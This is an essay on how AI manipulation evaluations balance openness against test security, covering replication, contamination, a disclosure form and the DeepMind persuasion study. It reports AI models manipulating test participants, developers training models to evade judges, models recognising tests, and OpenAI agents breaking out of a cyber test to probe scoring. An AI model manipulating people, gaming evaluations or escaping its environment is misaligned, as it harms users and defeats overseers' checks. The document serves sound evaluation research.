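A replacement form of an evaluation is useful only until its scenarios reach a model's training data. An evaluator who publishes the scenarios in a report will soon have to write another form, but readers can't check the score if the evaluator publishes nothing.

### The case for openness

Outsiders often find mistakes that a test's makers missed. Cruz and Aji give the example of GSM8k, a public set of school maths problems that researchers corrected. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 405B made the same number of errors on the original version, but on the corrected one Llama made eight times as many as Claude. The faulty questions had hidden this difference, and outsiders could fix them because they were public.

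Anyone can also run an open test on a new model without the developer's help. FAR.AI released the code for the Attempt-to-Persuade Eval and encouraged others to use it before deployment. Its paper *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* tested a year's worth of Gemini Pro versions and found that the rate of harmful attempts rose and fell with no clear trend. A company that reports only on its latest model would not reveal this variation.

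Published results also let outsiders dispute a developer's interpretation. Google DeepMind published the odds ratios and error bars from its study of Gemini 3 Pro, which allowed FAR.AI to argue that the study was too small.

King writes that Google DeepMind released the materials for its 2026 study in the hope that they would help protect people and advance the field, and that the company will keep refining its work with feedback from academics and other developers. Few research groups have the resources to design nine such experiments from scratch. Publishing descriptions of manipulative tactics may also protect potential victims, since Smith and colleagues found that participants were much harder to manipulate when the interface named the tactic.

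When an evaluation's methods are secret, readers have to trust the evaluator's competence and honesty, and the evaluator is often the company that wants to release the model.

### The case for secrecy

An evaluator can publish a withheld scenario later but can't take back a published one. Publishing transcripts from manipulation tests also carries a risk that publishing correct maths proofs doesn't, because someone else can use a transcript that changed people's minds as a script. The trick of asking for two or three dollars in MakeMePay takes one sentence to pass on. FAR.AI's post also includes complete replies in which Gemini 3 Pro argues for serious crimes. Attempt rates and a short redacted extract would have supported the post's main claim nearly as well.

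Fraudsters already know about guilt and false urgency, and they can ask a model to write their scripts. That is a good argument for publishing a list of tactics, but a weaker one for publishing which wording worked best on which people. An evaluator who tests dozens of pitches on thousands of participants produces findings that would be expensive for fraudsters to collect themselves.

Most of the benefits of openness come from publishing results, definitions and methods, while most of the harm comes from publishing scenarios and transcripts, so the evaluator can decide separately about each kind of material.

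### Test security and the Rorschach inkblots

Psychologists make a similar distinction between test materials and test data. Baruch College's *Information May Want to Be Free, But Is That Always Beneficial?* (2009) explains that access to test materials is usually limited to qualified professionals because people could otherwise learn to game the tests. The American Psychological Association's ethics code requires psychologists to make reasonable efforts to keep test questions and stimuli secure. It has a separate rule for test data, such as a client's answers and scores, which psychologists normally release if the client authorises it.

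The *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, which three American professional bodies publish jointly, also make test users responsible for security. But they expect test developers to document the evidence that a test works, so keeping the questions secret doesn't justify withholding the evidence of validity.

In 2009 these norms conflicted with Wikipedia's. The Rorschach test asks people what they see in ten inkblots, and psychologists use the answers to assess personality and emotional functioning. Wikipedia's editors had been arguing about whether to show even one. James Heilman, an emergency doctor in Moose Jaw, Canada, thought the argument absurd and posted all ten. According to Gizmodo's *All of Rorschach's Secrets Revealed*, Heilman also added research data on the most common responses, and a representative of the College of Psychologists of British Columbia complained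 that this violated the test's secrecy. The inkblots were out of copyright in the United States, so psychologists there could not bring a copyright claim like the one ETS brought against Kaplan.

KevinMD's *Has Wikipedia ruined the Rorschach test?* (2009) reports that psychologists compared Wikipedia's Rorschach page to an answer sheet for next year's SAT, the American college entrance exam, while the other side compared it to the Snellen eye chart, which anyone can memorise before a vision test.

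Publishing a test does more harm when the person taking it has a reason to cheat. Most patients want the right glasses, so a public eye chart does little harm, but a driver about to lose a licence may well memorise it. A developer that can't release its model until the manipulation score falls has a similar reason to cheat. A participant who gets the same payment for any answer has little reason to, although knowing about the study can still change their answers.

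The Rorschach was also hard to replace. Other tests served the same purposes, but according to KevinMD, the Rorschach had by far the most data behind it, and those data concerned ten particular images. An evaluator can avoid this problem by not basing years of comparisons on a handful of scenarios.

Scientific American's *Are Rorschach tests really any good?* questions the test's value in its headline. If a test measures little of value, a leak does little damage, and secrecy mostly protects the test's reputation. An evaluator who withholds scenarios should therefore publish enough other evidence for outsiders to judge whether the test is worth protecting.

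### Three kinds of reproducibility

People who ask for a "reproducible" evaluation may want any of three things, and each requires a different release.

| Kind of reproduction | What the evaluator must release | What a success shows |
|---|---|---|
| Recomputing the result from its data | Anonymised results, scoring thresholds and analysis code | The calculations are correct |
| Repeating the study with the same materials | Scenarios, all prompts, model version and settings, recruitment and payment details | The result was not a fluke or peculiar to one team |
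| Reaching the same conclusion with new materials | A precise claim, definitions, the population and the scoring method | The conclusion does not depend on the original scenarios |

The DeepMind paper makes the first kind easy for its efficacy results, because Akbulut and colleagues print the number of participants behind each odds ratio. In finance, 316 participants strengthened their belief after talking to the explicitly steered model and 328 did not. Among those who read the cards, 99 did and 489 did not. The odds ratio is

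(316 / 328) / (99 / 489) = 4.76

which matches the published figure. These counts combine all three countries, so they can't confirm the reported differences between India and the other two. They also can't confirm that the model used manipulative tactics in 30.3% of its responses. For that, a reader would need the judge's verdict on every response to check the arithmetic, and the transcripts to check the verdicts.

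Repeating the study requires the same model as well as the same materials. Publication does little harm to such a repeat, because Gemini 3 Pro can't learn from a paper that appeared after its training ended. But a developer may withdraw the original model, as FAR.AI found with some earlier versions of Gemini 2.5, and then the study can't be repeated even with all the materials.

The third kind of reproduction needs no scenarios from the original evaluator. Cruz and Aji give an example from maths. Researchers wrote GSM1k, a new set of problems designed to mirror GSM8k. Some models' accuracy was up to 13% lower on GSM1k than on GSM8k, so their scores on the public test had overstated their ability.

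*Manipulation Is Task-Dependent*, by Zaman, Nordby and Heiding, is a partial example for manipulation. The researchers tested six models in six environments. They developed their classification of the environments on the first five and kept the sixth, about sorting an email inbox, for a preregistered test. Because they chose all six environments themselves, the sixth is a weaker check than one from another team. Their conclusion that manipulation depends on the task is similar to the DeepMind team's finding that success in one domain does not predict success in another.

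The third kind is usually the most informative for a claim about a model's general tendency to manipulate, and it requires the least disclosure. But a failure is ambiguous, because the original conclusion may be wrong or the new scenarios may measure something slightly different. Someone has to see the original materials to settle a dispute about a particular score.

### The DeepMind study, item by item

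The next table gives a separate rating for each part of the DeepMind study. Google DeepMind has already published much of this material, so the ratings are judgements about a similar future study.

| Material | Value to replicators | Harm to later validity | Use to manipulators | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topics | High | Low: many studies use such topics | Low | Publish |
| Fictitious names | Low, except for an exact repeat | High: a model can recognise them and a participant can look them up | None | Withhold until retirement |
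| System prompts | High | High: a model can learn to recognise them | High for the list of tactics, lower for the covert goal alone | Describe publicly, share with vetted researchers |
| Tactic definitions | High | Low to moderate | Low: the tactics are familiar | Publish |
| Judge's instructions | High | High: a developer can train a model to evade the judge | Low | Share with vetted researchers, publish accuracy |
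| Transcripts | High | High: they reveal scenarios and strategies | High if the persuasion worked | Share with vetted researchers, publish redacted extracts |
| Effect sizes and counts | High | Low | Low, unless broken down by wording and type of person | Publish |

The paper describes the system prompts and the judge but does not print their instructions, and it mentions releasing the data only as an aim. King's announcement covers everything needed to run the human experiments, which would have to include the system prompts.

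Akbulut and colleagues took their eight tactics from a taxonomy they had published in 2024, so withholding the definitions would achieve little. Deciding what to publish about the judge is harder, because readers need to know how far to trust it. The team reports that the judge was right about 95% of the time on clear examples, but agreed with human reviewers on only 57% of a harder set, chosen from responses that an earlier judge had flagged. On a small sample from the harder set, experts agreed with the judge slightly more than with ordinary reviewers, but only at 0.15 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Publishing these figures helps readers see that a small difference between two models' tactic rates could come from the judge, and gives developers almost no help in evading it.

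The paper also prints the instructions for all four types of simulated participant word for word, which helps others repeat the simulations. But developers can now train a model against those same participants, so evaluators who want to use simulated participants to test later models should write new instructions.

Publishing the participants' materials has already exposed discrepancies that a summary would have hidden. The safe investment is the "Global Steady Fund" in the main text but the "Global Market Fund" in the appendix. The extra bonus for Indian participants in the finance experiment is ₹180 in the main text but ₹60 in the appendix's instructions. Someone repeating the experiment needs to know which amount is correct, because people may gamble more readily with the smaller sum. An evaluator checking whether a model recognises the study should try both names for the fund.

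### Between full release and none

The evaluator can publish a sample of the scenarios and keep the rest private. Readers can then see what the scenarios look like, but they can use the sample to judge the private ones only if the evaluator chose it at random. Suppose 24 scenarios in a bank of 240 are faulty. A random sample of 12 will contain no faulty ones about 27% of the time, and a sample of 24 about 7% of the time. An evaluator who picks the sample by hand could leave out all the faulty ones. Publishing even a small sample reveals the format, and Cruz and Aji warn that developers can over-optimise for a task when its public and private sets are alike.

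Releasing scenarios after they are retired eventually lets everyone inspect the whole test, but the inspection comes late. If a company released a model in March because of its score and the scenarios appear a year later, finding a mistake can't change that decision. The evaluator should wait to release scenarios until the replacement form is linked to the old scale and no close variants of the retired scenarios remain in use. Delay also doesn't make a good fraud script less dangerous, since it will work just as well in two years. For tasks with security risks, Cruz and Aji suggest redacting the dangerous parts instead of delaying release, and this is the better choice for transcripts in which manipulation succeeded.

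Vetted researchers can examine material that is too sensitive to publish. Angulo and colleagues describe one such investigation, held after OpenAI's agents broke out of a cyber test in July 2026. Two staff members of METR, an independent evaluation organisation, and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI had first said that the agents attacked another company, Hugging Face, to get the test's solutions, but the investigators concluded that the agents seemed mainly interested in how the scoring worked.

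That is a real correction to a company's account, but readers still have to trust the conditions of access. The investigators looked only at the agents' behaviour between 7 and 13 July and relied on OpenAI for technical details of the attack. OpenAI redacted some of the report, though according to a summary of the redactions, nothing important to the conclusions was missing. The investigators took no payment but accepted about $400,000 in credits for OpenAI's models. A manipulation evaluator who grants such access should let researchers publish criticism without approval and disclose what the researchers could not see. Each extra reader also adds a risk of leaks, which a secure enclave could reduce by letting researchers analyse transcripts without taking copies.

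Cruz and Aji want organisers to publish a cryptographic hash as a fingerprint before a sealed exam. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short code, and changing a single letter in the file produces a completely different code.

1. Put the scenarios, scoring rules, judge's instructions and analysis plan in one archive. Leaving out the judge's instructions would allow the evaluator to change a propensity score without touching a scenario.
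2. Encrypt the archive with a random key. Without this step, anyone who had a copy of the file could confirm that it was the real test by computing its fingerprint.
3. Publish the fingerprint before the test, somewhere that records the date and that the evaluator can't edit.
4. Release the archive and the key after retirement, so that anyone can recompute the fingerprint and compare.

A match proves that the archive existed on that date and has not changed since. It doesn't prove that the evaluator used those scenarios in the test, that they were any good, or that nobody had seen them. An evaluator could also publish fingerprints for ten different tests and later reveal only the test with the most convenient result. To rule this out, the evaluator should number the fingerprints and eventually account for every one.

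Replication by a second institute provides evidence that these measures cannot. If the second institute writes its own scenarios and finds the same difference between two models, the first institute's scenarios probably did not cause it. But two institutes that share a simulated target or a scenario generator may make the same mistakes. If the institutes work in different countries, a disagreement is hard to interpret because the same model may have different effects in each country. The institutes should agree in advance on the domains, the countries and how close the results must be to count as agreement, and should keep their scenarios secret from each other.

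### A disclosure form for each score

Angulo and colleagues propose that evaluators attach a short form to every score they publish. Evaluators can complete its four fields without revealing any scenarios. *Strata* lists the subgroups for which the evaluator reports separate results. *Elicitation budget* covers the test software and the effort spent getting the best performance from the model, including the number of attempts. *Contamination controls* has a separate entry for each of the five contamination routes. *Regeneration* records whether others can produce new test items by the same procedure.

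This is how an evaluator might complete the form for an invented test of one model, using private scenarios and a simulated target.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Strata | Four domains, chosen before scoring, with ten scenarios and an interval for each |
| Elicitation budget | Version 2.1 of the test software; high reasoning setting; 100 runs per scenario, averaged |
| Direct contamination | Controlled: the scenarios had never left the evaluator's machines |
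| Derivative contamination | Not controlled: twelve scenarios draw on published fraud cases |
| Temporal contamination | Not applicable: no scenario depends on a later event |
| Distributional contamination | Unknown: the evaluator ran no versions with altered details |
| Acquired contamination | Not applicable: the model had no web access, files or tools |
| Regeneration | Generator private; do not compare scores after December 2027 without a new link |

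"Unknown" is a valid entry, but the evaluator should say whether the answer is impossible to verify, unchecked or confidential. Outside evaluators usually can't inspect a developer's training data, so requiring a definite answer would encourage false claims. Even evaluators acting in good faith can easily overclaim. One of Angulo and colleagues' own examples listed acquired contamination as controlled because the network was off and someone had reviewed the transcripts. Under a rule they wrote later, the entry becomes "unknown" because nobody had monitored whether the model broke out of its environment.

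Angulo and colleagues audited how much evaluators already disclose. Their two outside coders examined 41 documents: 12 system cards, 20 benchmark papers and nine third-party reports. The final rates cover 38 of them. The coders considered only the first capability test in each document's main text.

Only 13% of the documents fully reported the elicitation budget, although 92% mentioned at least part of it. Of all the documents, 39% gave separate results for subgroups and 11% stated whether the test could be regenerated. Only 5% fully addressed direct contamination, and none addressed all five routes. None of the 12 system cards fully reported any item. Angulo and colleagues point out that a system card covers dozens of tests in limited space, so brevity may explain the omissions better than concealment does.

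The exact percentages are uncertain because the coders often disagreed. Angulo and colleagues measured agreement with kappa, which is 0 when two people agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they agree perfectly. The median kappa across the eight items was 0.21. When one coder judged five documents a second time, the kappa between the two attempts was 0.84.

The median kappa is low partly because of how kappa treats rare answers. On derivative contamination, the coders agreed on about 79% of the documents but kappa was 0, because almost none of the documents had any information on it and two careless coders would have agreed nearly as often. Rarity doesn't explain the poor agreement on strata and acquired contamination, where the instructions left too much to the coders' judgement. One of the study's authors settled the disputed entries, and different decisions could have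 put the 39% for subgroup results between 14% and 51%. The finding that disclosure is poor is much more reliable than any single figure.

Completing the form should be easier than coding someone else's document, because evaluators know what they did. But nobody has tested whether evaluators fill it in consistently or whether readers understand it. The entries are also self-reported, so readers can easily spot a missing control but can't tell from the form whether a claim is false.

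For manipulation tests, the evaluator should add lines to the form to fill the gaps in the five-route scheme: what the participants or the simulated target knew about the method, whether the developer has seen the judge's instructions, and how often the model recognised that it was being tested.
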